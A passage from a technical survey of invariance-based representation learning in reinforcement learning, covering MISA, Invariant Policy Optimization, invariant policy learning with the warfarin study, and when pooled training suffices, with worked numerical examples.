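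When the target is noisy, that change penalizes even an invariant predictor for the noise, because positive and negative derivatives from different samples no longer cancel. In the example, the new penalties are 400 and 1,600 for $\hat Y = X_1$ but only about 73 and 148 for the pooled rule, which uses the spurious feature. The method is better suited to targets that the invariant features determine almost exactly.

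*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) makes $\lambda$ the output of a second trainable function instead of a fixed value chosen by hand. This function is trained to increase the penalty while the encoder is trained to reduce the total loss. But a larger $\lambda$ always increases a positive penalty, so the second function tends towards the largest value it can produce. The paper's proof that a solution exists assumes bounded parameters, and choosing that bound partly replaces choosing $\lambda$ by hand.

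All these methods need a target to predict, which for an agent could be the reward, the next observation or the return. Zhang and colleagues tried IRM on the critic, a network that estimates return. The critic's training target includes its own estimate of later rewards, so the target changes during training and may depend on a nuisance feature. Their own method for images predicts rewards and next observations, which the agent records rather than estimates.

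### Nonlinear MISA, part by part

The second MISA method gives the agent two codes for each observation. A shared code $z$ is meant to contain the latent state, and a private code $h$ is meant to contain everything else. The method has seven parts:

| Part | Input | Output | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder $\phi$ | observation | $z$ | one |
| Private encoder $\psi_e$ | observation | $h$ | one per environment |
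| Shared dynamics $f_s$ | $z$ and action | next $z$ | one |
| Private dynamics $f_e$ | $h$ and action | next $h$ | one per environment |
| Decoder $D$ | predicted next $z$ and $h$ | next observation | one |
| Reward model $r$ | $z$, action and actual next $z$ | reward | one |
| Classifier $C$ | $z$ | probability of each environment | one |

The dynamics loss compares the predicted next observation with the actual one:

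$$J_D = \sum_e \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\| D\big(f_s(\phi(x),a),\, f_e(\psi_e(x),a)\big) - x' \big\|^2\Big]$$

The decoder prevents a trivial solution. If the method only had to predict the next code, an encoder that gave every image the same code would make perfect predictions. The reward loss is

$$J_R = \sum_e \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(\phi(x),a,\phi(x')) - R\big)^2\Big]$$

Neither loss keeps irrelevant information out of $z$, so Zhang and colleagues add the classifier, which tries to guess from $z$ which environment an observation came from. The encoder is rewarded for making the guess uncertain. Entropy, written $H$, measures that uncertainty, and is highest when the classifier gives every environment the same probability. The full loss for the shared parts is

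$$J = J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H\big(C(\phi(x))\big)$$

where $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ set the importance of the reward and classifier terms.

In each training cycle, the agent takes one step in each environment and stores the transition under that environment's label. It then draws a batch of stored transitions from each environment and makes three updates. The first changes the private components to reduce $J_D$, the second changes the shared encoder and models to reduce $J$, and the third trains the classifier, against the encoder, to guess the environment more accurately.

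Suppose the agent films a cart-pole in two rooms, one with a red wall and one with a blue wall. The decoder needs the wall's colour to reproduce the next image, but it can get the colour from the private code. If the shared code $z$ contained the colour, the classifier could identify the room and the loss would rise, so training removes the colour from $z$.

MISA combines two kinds of invariance. It shares one reward model and one dynamics model across environments, which encourages $z$ to predict rewards and transitions the same way in each. Because both models train on squared error, they match only average outcomes, while a model-irrelevance abstraction requires the full distribution over the next group to match. The classifier adds the requirement that $z$ itself have the same distribution in every environment, which the definition of a model-irrelevance abstraction does not include.

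The loss also doesn't guarantee that $z$ contains the whole latent state. Each private encoder receives the entire observation, so it can store the pole's velocity as well as the wall's colour, and the private dynamics can then predict the next image without $z$. The reward model doesn't need the velocity either. A shared code without the velocities can therefore minimise both $J_D$ and $J_R$. Training the encoder to support a critic as well would discourage this, because return depends on velocity.

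### How the classifier can delete the real state

The classifier term can actively remove such information. Suppose the batches are of equal size and the classifier is as accurate as possible. Let $p_e(z)$ be the distribution of the shared code in environment $e$. The classifier then gives environment $e$ the probability

$$C_e(z) = \frac{p_e(z)}{\sum_{e'} p_{e'}(z)}$$

With $N$ environments, its average entropy is $\log N - I(E;Z)$, where $I(E;Z)$ is the mutual information between the environment label and the code, which measures how much the code reveals about the label. The term therefore adds a penalty of $\alpha_C\, I(E;Z)$, plus a constant. This penalty is zero only if $p_e$ is the same in every environment.

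Suppose the encoder is perfect, so that $z$ is exactly the latent state. Then $p_e$ describes how often the agent visits each state in environment $e$. These frequencies can differ even when the environments share dynamics, because they also depend on where episodes start and how the agent behaves. If either differs between environments, training penalizes the perfect encoder, and deleting part of the true state reduces the penalty.

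For example, suppose the pole is upright 90% of the time in the first environment and 50% in the second, because episodes in the second start with larger leans. The reward is 1 when the pole is upright and 0 otherwise. A code that records whether the pole is upright has a mutual information of 0.10 with the environment label, using natural logarithms. If the encoder discards this information, the best guess of the reward is always 0.7, with a mean squared error of 0.21. Discarding it lowers the total loss once $\alpha_C$ is more than about twice $\alpha_R$. The image predictions don't get worse, because the private code can still record the lean.

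The objective protects velocity even less. If velocity's distribution differs between environments, deleting it reduces the classifier loss without increasing $J_R$, so any positive $\alpha_C$ favours the deletion unless something else, such as a critic, depends on velocity. Different starting states therefore help linear MISA find the causes of the reward, but push the encoder in nonlinear MISA to discard those causes.

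The problem disappears if episodes start the same way in every environment and the agent's behaviour depends only on the latent state, because the shared dynamics then produce the same state frequencies. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues uses one policy in all environments, and late in training that policy may depend roughly only on the latent state, but early on it may still respond to the wall's colour. Their loss also allows a different policy to collect the data in each environment.

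Arjovsky and colleagues give a similar warning for classification. Suppose 50% of the examples in one environment and 90% in another are positive. If the features must have the same distribution in both, a classifier that is perfect in the first environment labels half the examples in the second as positive. Its accuracy there is at most 60%, because it can correctly label 50% of the examples as positive and another 10% as negative. Arjovsky and colleagues incorrectly put the limit at 20%.

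*Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective* (Norman and Meir, 2025) uses almost the same layout as MISA, with a shared encoder, one private encoder per environment and a common decoder. The method has no rewards or labels, so it defines invariance as equal feature distributions and trains the shared code towards the same normal distribution in every environment. This is reasonable when only the nuisance features vary. An agent that visits different states in different environments would face the same problem as with MISA, because the method replaces the classifier but still matches distributions.

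A milder form of the classifier method may do less damage. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies one to robots that follow spoken or written instructions but can learn to guess the task from the scene instead. A classifier tries to predict the task from the visual code, and the encoder is trained to make this difficult. The code never has to become completely uninformative about the task, because continually changing the visual cues during training can be enough to make the policy use the instruction.

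### Newer ways to protect the state

Another approach adds a loss that requires the code to keep what the agent needs for control. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the encoder so that a model can predict the agent's action from the codes before and after it. If two actions lead to different outcomes but the encoder gives both outcomes the same code, the model can't distinguish the actions.

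In the simplified cart-pole, the action loss would keep the velocity in the code. Two successive angles reveal the velocity at the first step but not the push, because the push affects the velocity first and the angle one step later. To recover the push, the code must include the velocity before and after it. The action loss doesn't require the angle, but the angle determines the reward, so a reward loss can preserve it. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics* presents the action loss as a useful bias, not a guarantee that the code captures all the dynamics.

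*CF-JEPA* (2026) splits the code into a part that the agent's actions can affect and a part they can't, then plans using only the first. It needs no reward data, since the agent plans towards a goal image. The method assumes that the agent can't affect visual distractions, which is plausible for a moving background. But things the agent can't affect can still matter to its plan. A robot crossing a road, for example, can't control the traffic but must account for it to cross safely.

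*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) criticises model-based methods as hard to scale because they must learn a full model of the environment before they can remove irrelevant features. This criticism applies to MISA, whose decoder must reproduce the wall as well as the pole. The paper's alternative builds on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence future states. Like CF-JEPA, this approach favours features the agent can control, whether or not they matter for reward.

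*VIGOR* (2026) uses no distracting environments in training. It alters clean images, some weakly and some strongly, and trains the model's predictions in code space to stay consistent under the alterations. It can compare two versions of the same image, so the agent doesn't need to visit the same states equally often in different environments. The designer must instead know which alterations leave the task unchanged. For example, recolouring a wall is safe, but recolouring a traffic light can change what the agent should do.

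With still more prior knowledge, invariance training is unnecessary. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalPPO, an algorithm that receives only the variables its designers have marked as relevant. This guarantees that the policy ignores the spurious ones, but the designers must already know what IRM and MISA try to learn.

### Invariant Policy Optimization

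An agent may not need to predict rewards or observations at all if it can find out directly which actions work everywhere. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, adapt IRM in this way. They call the training settings domains, which correspond to environments here. Their method, IPO, looks for an encoder $\Phi$ and an action predictor $\pi$ that solve

$$\max_{\Phi,\,\pi} \sum_e G^e(\pi\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar\pi} G^e(\bar\pi\circ\Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

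where $G^e$ is the expected total reward in environment $e$. This is again the weakest condition on the target, with the best action in place of the best prediction. The features may have different distributions, and so may the rewards and next states that follow from them. IPO can therefore handle some changes that MISA excludes. In one of their tasks, a robot opens doors whose hinges have different amounts of friction, which changes the latent dynamics. A single way of pulling the door may still work best for all of them.

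The algorithm turns the constraint into a game:

1. Give each environment its own policy, and let the agent act on the average of these policies.
2. Update the first environment's policy to increase the reward that the average policy earns in that environment, while the other policies stay fixed.
3. Do the same for each of the other environments in turn, then repeat.

Sonar and colleagues make the updates with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. For discrete actions, they average the policies' scores for each action and convert the averages into probabilities. For continuous actions, they average the policies' means and standard deviations. The game is in equilibrium when no policy can improve the result in its own environment by changing alone. Under mild technical assumptions, the equilibria are exactly the invariant policies.

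A game in which each policy has a single weight shows how this can suppress a spurious feature. Suppose the reward is highest when the two weights average 0.6 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, and both weights start at 0.5. The first policy moves its weight to 0.7 to bring the average to 0.6. The second then moves its weight to 0.1 to bring the average to 0.4, and the first responds by moving to 1.1. The weights keep moving apart without limit because no average maximizes the reward in both environments.

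If each weight must stay between −2 and 2, the first policy's weight ends at 2 and the second's at −1.2, so their average is 0.4. Pooled training would give 0.5 if both environments were equally sensitive to the weight. If the best weights were instead 0.6 and −0.4, the policies' weights would end at 2 and −2, and their average would be zero. In this simple case, the game removes a feature whose useful direction reverses between environments but only weakens one whose direction stays the same.

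Sonar and colleagues usually omit the encoder by setting $\Phi$ to the identity, so the policy receives the raw observation. They argue that the policy can then ignore spurious features itself. It can, but IPO's constraint no longer requires it to. In a block MDP, an agent that decodes the latent state and acts on it can be optimal in every environment. Any policy that earns the highest pooled reward must then also be optimal in each environment, so it already satisfies the constraint.

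In one of their tasks, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trains with red and green keys and is tested with a grey one. A policy can be optimal with both training colours and still do anything when the key is grey. With the identity encoder, the same policies satisfy both the IPO and pooled-training objectives, so any advantage of IPO must come from the path that training takes.

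## The argument that pooling the data is enough

If the policy receives the raw observation, IPO and pooled training have the same solutions in a block MDP. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) argue more generally, in *Invariant Policy Learning*, that if the agent observes every relevant variable, pooled training finds the policy with the best worst-case reward. On their account, invariance matters only when a relevant variable is hidden. One of them, Jonas Peters, helped to develop ICP, so they are not hostile to the approach.

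### A model with one decision per round

Their model is a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each round consists of one observation, one action and one reward. A doctor who chooses a dose for each new patient faces roughly this problem. The action affects the reward but not the next observation, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. The agent learns from a fixed record of rounds in which an earlier policy chose the actions, and doesn't experiment itself.

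In each round, the world produces observed variables $X$ and hidden variables $U$. The agent sees $X$, chooses an action $A$ and receives the reward

$$R = f(X, U, A, \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise. The function $f$ and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment, so environments differ only in how they generate $X$ and $U$. Saengkyongam and colleagues judge a policy $\pi$ by its average reward in the environment where it does worst:

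$$V(\pi) = \inf_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \mathbb{E}^{\pi,e}[R]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ contains all possible environments, including those absent from the training data.

### Why pooling works when nothing relevant is hidden

Suppose an environment can affect the reward only through variables the agent observes. The expected reward $Q(x,a)$ for taking action $a$ after observing $x$ is then the same in every environment. Given enough data, pooled training learns $Q$ and picks the action with the highest $Q(x,a)$ for each $x$. No other policy does better for any observation, or therefore in any environment, however often each observation occurs there. The pooled policy therefore has the highest possible worst-case expected reward across environments. Enough data from a single environment would lead to the same policy.

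This condition still allows hidden variables that influence the reward, as long as their distribution given the observation is the same in every environment, because they then act like ordinary noise. Hidden variables cause problems when their relation to the observation changes between environments.

The proof also assumes full support, which means roughly that any observation possible in one environment is possible in all of them. Saengkyongam and colleagues make this assumption explicitly to exclude extrapolation. Under this assumption, an agent with unlimited training data will have seen examples like every observation it meets later.

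### How a hidden variable makes pooling fail

Saengkyongam and colleagues illustrate the other case with two observed variables, one hidden variable and two actions:

$$X_1 = \gamma_e U + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = \alpha_e + \varepsilon_2$$

$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_1 X_2 + U + \varepsilon_R & \text{if } A=0 \\ \beta_2 X_2 - U + \varepsilon_R & \text{if } A=1 \end{cases}$$

The numbers $\gamma_e$ and $\alpha_e$ depend on the environment. For the calculations below, let $U$ and all the noise terms be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

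Start with $\beta_1=\beta_2$. The contribution of $X_2$ is then the same for both actions, and the agent only decides whether to add $U$ to its reward or subtract it. It can't see $U$, but $X_1$ offers a clue. In an environment with $\gamma=1$, a positive $X_1$ suggests a positive $U$, so the best policy chooses action 0 when $X_1$ is positive and action 1 when it is negative. Compared with ignoring $X_1$, this policy gains on average

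$$\mathbb{E}[U \cdot \mathrm{sign}(X_1)] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma^2+1}}$$

per round. The gain is about 0.56 when $\gamma=1$. When $\gamma=-1$, the clue points the wrong way and the same policy loses about 0.56 per round. A policy that reads only $X_2$ avoids the loss but also gives up the gain.

More data from the same environments would not correct the mistake. If the training environments have $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=2$, then $X_1$ is a helpful clue in both, and an agent trained on the pooled data will rely on it, however many rounds the data include. Pooling avoids the mistake only if the training environments cancel out, as they would with equal amounts of data from $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=-1$. If the agent could observe $U$ directly, it would gain about 0.80 per round in every environment and would learn from the pooled data to ignore $X_1$.

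### Invariant sets and invariant policies

A set $S$ of observed variables is invariant if, when the agent's actions depend only on $S$, the distribution of the reward given $S$ is the same in every environment. Saengkyongam and colleagues define this using the causal graph, where $S$ must block every path from the environment to the reward. An invariant policy is one that uses only the variables in some invariant set.

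In the example, $\{X_2\}$ is invariant but $\{X_1,X_2\}$ is not, because the best estimate of $U$ from $X_1$ is $\gamma X_1/(\gamma^2+1)$, which changes from $0.5X_1$ to $0.4X_1$ as $\gamma$ goes from 1 to 2. Adding other variables to a set that contains $X_1$ can't make it invariant.

With equal $\beta$ coefficients, the invariant policy has nothing useful to do. It becomes useful if $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=-1$, because the sign of $X_2$ then helps to determine the better action. Let $\alpha=0$ and train one policy on $X_2$ alone and another on both variables, in an environment with $\gamma=1$. Their average rewards per round are:

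| Variables the policy reads | $\gamma=1$ (training) | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

The policy that uses both variables performs better in training and worse in the other two environments. When $\gamma=0$, $X_1$ is pure noise, and following it still reduces the agent's reward.

An environment like the one with $\gamma=0$ is called confounding-removing. In such an environment, the variables that can't belong to any invariant set carry no information about the hidden variables.

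### The worst-case guarantee

Theorem 1 of Saengkyongam and colleagues assumes the model above, with full support, and at least one invariant set. Under these assumptions, the invariant policy with the highest average reward in the training environments earns at least as much in every environment, including new ones, as the best policy that ignores the observation and always takes the same action.

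With two further assumptions, no policy of any kind has a better worst case:

- Every hidden variable affects the reward directly. This ensures that one invariant set contains all the others. Without it, two invariant sets may compete, and the better one in training may be the worse one elsewhere.
- For every environment, there is a confounding-removing environment in which the observed variables have the same distribution.

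The proof pairs each environment with its confounding-removing counterpart. In the counterpart, variables outside the largest invariant set are useless, so no policy can earn more than the best invariant policy. That policy earns the same in both environments, because the observed variables have the same distribution and their relation to the reward is unchanged. Another policy may earn more in the original environment, but its worst-case reward can't be higher than the best invariant policy's.

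In the example, changing $\gamma$ alone doesn't meet the requirement of equal distributions, because $X_1$ has variance 2 when $\gamma=1$ but only 1 when $\gamma=0$. The set of environments must also include one in which $X_1$ is pure noise with variance 2. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that the assumption holds if environments can set the affected variables arbitrarily.

A designer who expects milder changes may reasonably prefer to use the clue. If $\gamma$ is never below 0.5, following $X_1$ in the equal-$\beta$ example gains at least 0.36 per round in every environment, and an invariant policy gives up this gain to protect against a reversal that never happens. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) describes the same trade-off for prediction with hidden confounders, where causal and correlation-based solutions are each optimal for different kinds of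 change. Invariance can also do better on average, not just in the worst case. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proves for a linear model that pooled regression has a larger squared error than invariant regression, averaged over unseen tasks, when the coefficients that vary between tasks are centred around zero, so that the clue is as likely to mislead as to help.

Choosing an action requires less than full invariance. If an environment adds 3 to the reward for every action, the reward distribution changes but the best action doesn't. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023) therefore requires only that the effect of choosing one action over another, given the variables in $S$, stay the same across environments. It proves guarantees similar to both parts of Theorem 1. In a partly simulated study of mobile-health interventions, a policy based on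 a set of variables that met this requirement generalized better to new environments than a policy that used all the available information.

Hidden variables don't always make invariance better than pooling, however. If the environment changes the distribution of $U$ and $U$ affects the reward directly, no invariant set exists. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) simulates a prediction problem of this kind, in which the average of the hidden variable differs between environments. The outcome rises with $X$ within each environment but falls with $X$ in the pooled data, so pooled regression learns a slope with the wrong sign, and IRM behaves similarly. In this case the agent needs information about which environment it is in, which neither pooling nor invariance provides.

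### Testing for invariance with data from another policy

To apply Theorem 1, the agent has to find the invariant sets. Saengkyongam and colleagues test every subset of the observed variables, as ICP does. They then train a policy on each accepted subset and keep the policy with the highest estimated reward. ICP instead intersects the accepted subsets, which could discard useful information.

The policy that gathered the data can make an invariant set look non-invariant. In the equal-$\beta$ example, suppose this policy chose action 0 with probability 0.8 when $X_1$ was positive and 0.2 when it was negative. The average reward given $X_2$ is then about $\beta X_2 + 0.34$ in the environment with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta X_2 - 0.34$ in the one with $\gamma=-1$. A direct test would reject $\{X_2\}$, although the difference comes entirely from actions that depended on $X_1$. If the actions had depended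 only on $X_2$, the average would have been the same in both environments.

The remedy is to draw a new sample from the record that looks as if another policy, $\pi^S$, had chosen the actions using only the variables in $S$. If $\pi^0$ is the policy that gathered the data, each recorded round gets the weight

$$r = \frac{\pi^S(a \mid x_S)}{\pi^0(a \mid x)}$$

and rounds with larger weights are more likely to enter the new sample. Let $\pi^S$ choose each action with probability 0.5. A round in which $\pi^0$ made its likely choice has weight $0.5/0.8=0.625$, and a round in which it made its unlikely choice has weight $0.5/0.2=2.5$. In the new sample, the actions no longer depend on $X_1$, the differences of 0.34 disappear, and $\{X_2\}$ can pass the test.

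This works only if $\pi^0$ sometimes tried every action that $\pi^S$ might take. If the agent always followed the sign of $X_1$, the record has no rounds showing what the other action would have earned. Resampling also wastes data, because the proof that the test keeps its error rate requires the new sample to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of recorded rounds.

If a set is invariant under one policy that reads only its variables, it is invariant under all such policies, so one choice of $\pi^S$ is enough in principle. But the choice affects what the test can detect. Saengkyongam and colleagues predict the reward from the variables in $S$ and check whether the average prediction error differs between environments. In the example, $X_1$ averages zero in every environment. If $\pi^S$ always takes the same action, the average error is then also zero in every environment,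 even for the non-invariant set $\{X_1,X_2\}$. A policy whose actions depend on $X_1$ can reveal the difference. One version of the method therefore uses half the data to search for a policy that makes differences easy to detect, and the other half to run the test.

In a version of the example with three actions, the test was run 500 times at each of several sample sizes, from 1,000 to 81,000 rounds. It accepted $\{X_2\}$ at a high rate for every sample size and accepted the other subsets less often as the sample grew. Dividing the same number of rounds among more environments made the test better at rejecting wrong sets.

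Even with a perfect test on the training environments, the guarantee for new environments requires the assumption that any set invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. If the training environments are too alike, the agent may accept $X_1$ and lose the theorem's guarantee.

### The warfarin study

Saengkyongam and colleagues also tested their method on medical records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely from person to person. The records cover 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents and include the dose that turned out to be best for each patient.

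They turned the records into a bandit problem with three actions: a low, medium or high dose. The reward depends on the distance between the patient's best dose and the median best dose in the chosen category. The published formula sets the reward equal to this distance, which would reward bad doses, so a minus sign is presumably missing. The agent could use the ten most predictive patient features (four demographic, four clinical and two genetic). The policy that generated the training data chose doses from body mass index alone, with some randomness.

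The records don't include the continent, so Saengkyongam and colleagues grouped the 21 research groups into four environments by the racial composition of their patients. They trained on three environments and tested on the fourth, using each environment as the test in turn. They compared three methods. The first took the 20 feature sets with the strongest evidence of invariance and kept the three with the highest estimated reward. The second chose the three best sets by estimated reward alone. The third used all ten features.

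All three methods performed about equally well in every test environment, so invariance neither helped nor hurt. The pooling result predicts this if the ten features capture most of what differs between the groups, but it would also happen if the environments were too similar. An ICP-style analysis identified no single feature as a definite cause of the reward, but it indicated that race, the gene VKORC1, or both were among the causes.

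To create a case where invariance should help, they then removed the two genetic features and added an artificial one. This feature was the dose predicted from the removed genes, multiplied by a factor that differed between environments. The genes served as $U$ and the artificial feature as $X_1$. The invariant method now beat both alternatives in most test environments. It performed nearly as well as a version designed to ignore the artificial feature, except in one environment, where it failed to exclude that feature. This was probably because the feature's relation to the reward varied too little across the other three environments for the test to detect.

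The experiment confirms that the method can detect the kind of problem it was designed for. It is weak evidence that such problems are common in medicine, because the problem appeared only after the experimenters built it into the data.

### What follows for block MDPs

In a block MDP, each observation comes from exactly one latent state, so the observation leaves out nothing relevant. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove their result only for single decisions and leave problems with many steps to future work. The reasoning still applies to those problems, because a policy that acts on the latent state can be optimal in every environment. With unlimited data and a network able to represent that policy, successful pooled training should find the right action for every observation that occurs in training.

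This suggests, though they do not prove it, that a spurious feature in a block MDP causes harm only when the training data are limited or the test observations lie outside the training support. The pooling result covers neither case.

The cart-pole with a noisy angle sensor is different because the noise hides the true angle. The copy corresponds to $X_1$, and its factor $k$ corresponds to $\gamma$. Pooled training gave the copy a weight of 0.3, and more data from the same two environments would not reduce it. A single camera image causes the same problem by hiding the pole's velocity. If the image includes a speedometer whose scale differs between rooms, using it helps the agent in training but will mislead it in a new room. Giving the agent several frames removes its need for the speedometer.

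#### Limited data

With a perfect angle sensor, enough data would reduce the copy's weight to zero, but a finite sample leaves a small error. Suppose the agent uses linear regression to predict a noisy quantity proportional to the angle, and that its inputs are the angle and the copy. If the angle varies equally in all environments, the error from estimating the weights is proportional to

$$1 + \frac{(k-\bar k)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(k)}$$

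in an environment with factor $k$, where $\bar k$ and $\mathrm{Var}(k)$ are the mean and variance of the factor over the training data. An agent that uses only the angle has a value of 1. With equal amounts of data from $k=1$ and $k=2$, the value averages 2 in training but is 10 in the test environment with $k=3$. If the training factors are 1 and 1.1, the value in the test environment is 1,522. With 1,000 samples, this estimation error is then about one and a half times the variance of the noise in the target. It still goes to zero as the sample grows, unlike the error from a hidden variable.

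The formula is a special case of a quantity in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023). They study problems in which the inputs change between training and test but the target's relation to them does not. If that relation belongs to a known family with finitely many parameters, they prove that ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data is the best possible method in the worst case, up to a constant factor. For linear regression with normal noise, maximum likelihood is least squares. Their result strongly supports pooling, but an agent that knows the copy is irrelevant has a smaller family to choose from and can do better. Invariance methods are meant to provide that knowledge by comparing environments.

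The result of Ge and colleagues also fails if the true relation lies outside the chosen model family. No model in the family can then match the relation everywhere, and the one that best fits the training data may fit other data poorly.

#### Missing support

Ge and colleagues don't require training and test inputs to overlap closely, because a correct family such as straight lines says how to continue beyond the data. A large neural network has no such restriction. In the noiseless cart-pole, let $\theta$ be the angle and $c$ the copy, and consider the estimate

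$$\hat\theta = \theta + 0.1\,(c-\theta)(c-2\theta)$$

It is exactly right in both training environments, because the extra term is zero when $c=\theta$ and when $c=2\theta$. In the test environment, a lean of 5 degrees produces a copy of 15, and the estimate is 10. The mistake could not be detected from the two training environments, however much data was collected there.

Full support is a strong assumption in this setting. A lean of 5 degrees never occurs with a copy of 15 in training, and a picture of a blue wall never occurs in a red room. If every observation could occur in every environment, the environments would differ only in how often each observation appeared, which excludes most of the changes Zhang and colleagues designed MISA to handle.

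Missing support doesn't necessarily favor invariance over pooling either. An encoder that outputs $\hat\theta$ gives the true angle in both training environments, so it satisfies IRM's constraint as well as the correct encoder does, and MISA's classifier can't distinguish the two. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that, without prior knowledge, we have no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the combined support of the training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) cites a proof that, for linear problems, pooled training remains optimal even for extrapolation, though extrapolation is exponentially harder than interpolation.

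Linear MISA avoids the false estimate if it selects the angle and drops the copy, because a later network then never receives $c$. Pooled training can also avoid it if the factor $k$ varies more widely, because each new value rules out some false estimates. A factor that ranges continuously from 0.5 to 4 would also bring the test environment within the training support. Zhang and colleagues pooled data from only the factors 1 and 2 and found that the trained agent failed at a factor of 3 even when it received the true state without noise, which is consistent with missing support.

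## The argument for keeping what differs between environments

Invariance methods and ordinary pooled training usually search for one policy that acts the same way in a given state in every environment. Such a policy can't do well in all of them if the best action in that state differs between environments. To do well in all of them, the agent has to represent some of the differences that an invariance method would remove.

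### When no single abstraction fits

MISA excludes this case by requiring that no environment change the mechanisms behind the reward's ancestors. Zhang and colleagues write in an appendix that if one did, ICP would still find the right variables, but keeping them would not give a model-irrelevance abstraction for all the environments together.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to stop just in front of a shelf, and its state consists of its distance from the shelf and its speed. Full braking slows it by 4 m/s² on dry concrete but only 1 m/s² on a wet floor, so from 2 m/s it needs 0.5 metres to stop on dry concrete and 2 metres on the wet floor. At that speed and 2 metres from the shelf, it should brake at once if the floor is wet but drive another 1.5 metres before braking if it is dry. Distance and speed are the right variables on both floors, but if the encoder groups a wet-floor observation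 with a dry-floor observation of the same distance and speed, braking leads to different next speeds, which violates the second condition for a model-irrelevance abstraction.

Adding friction to the state solves the problem. The next distance and speed then depend on the current distance, speed, friction and action in the same way on every floor, so an abstraction that keeps distance, speed and friction satisfies both conditions. The agent still has to determine the friction. A camera may help if wet floors shine, though MISA's environment classifier would train the encoder to discard the shine. If the floors look alike, friction is a hidden variable, and the agent can infer it only from how the robot has been moving.

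Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) object more generally in *AdaRL* that what all environments share may shrink as the number of environments grows, so more varied data can leave an invariant agent with less information to use.

### What a near-optimal agent has to remember

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent must sometimes keep what differs between environments. Their agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It compresses everything it has seen, including the current observation, into a memory, and chooses its action using only that memory and its goal.

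The theorem concerns two environments, one goal and one state that satisfy two conditions:

- In each environment, every policy close enough to optimal reaches this state at some fixed time $t$ with probability at least $\rho$. The time may differ between the environments.
- Each environment has a set of good actions in this state, all worth at least $\Delta$ more than any action outside the set. The two sets have no action in common.

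Suppose a policy's expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in both environments. A bad action in the shared state costs at least $\Delta$, discounted by $\gamma^t$, and the policy reaches that state with probability at least $\rho$. Once there, it can therefore choose a bad action with probability at most

$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^t\,\Delta}$$

Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the values for the two environments. The policy picks an action from the first environment's good set with probability at least $1-\eta_1$ in the first environment and at most $\eta_2$ in the second, because the sets don't overlap. Since the action depends only on the memory and the goal, the contents of the memory must differ too:

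$$\mathrm{TV}(M_1, M_2) \;\ge\; 1-\eta_1-\eta_2$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are the distributions of the memory in the shared state, and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The distance would be zero if the memory contained no information about the floor. Suppose the robot always reaches the 2-metre mark at step 10, with $\gamma=0.99$, $\Delta=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. Then $\eta$ is about 0.11 on each floor, and the distance must be at least 0.78.

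The agent doesn't have to remember every difference. If the two sets of good actions overlap, one action can work in both environments, as when the same pull opens doors with different amounts of friction. The theorem also doesn't imply that the memory contains a full model of the dynamics. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can approximately reconstruct the transition probabilities from the memory only under a further assumption, that the memory also predicts the values of a suitable set of additional goals.

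The theorem was tested in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork and the agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end. The "up" and "down" actions work normally in one environment and are swapped in the other. Over eight training runs, an agent without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time. An agent that saw a window of three steps, including its own actions, succeeded 88% of the time, and two agents with recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, succeeded 75% and 78% of the time. An agent without memory that received the environment label always succeeded.

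The 19% overstates the need for memory, because an agent that always pressed "up" would succeed half the time. The recurrent agents probably failed because of training difficulties, since even one that received the label scored only 78%. Still, the agents with memory trained on both environments without labels, so an agent can learn to distinguish environments from pooled training if its policy has access to its own history.

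### One small variable per environment

Other methods train one model for all environments and store what differs between them in a short vector of numbers for each environment, usually written $\theta$. This vector adjusts the model.

*Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with MISA, extends the block MDP with a vector $\theta$ for each environment. All environments share the latent states and the reward function, but $\theta$ determines the transition probabilities. The method learns an encoder that maps observations to codes, a function that maps each environment's label to a value of $\theta$, and a dynamics model that predicts the next code from the current code, the action and $\theta$. An extra loss term makes the distance between two values of $\theta$ match the difference between the next-state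 distributions the model predicts from them, so floors with similar friction get similar vectors.

An error in $\theta$ affects the agent much as an error in the dynamics model does. Let $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ be the largest differences in reward and in transition probabilities between observations that the encoder groups together. Let $\epsilon_\theta$ be the error in $\theta$ and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. The agent's estimate of an action's value is then wrong by at most

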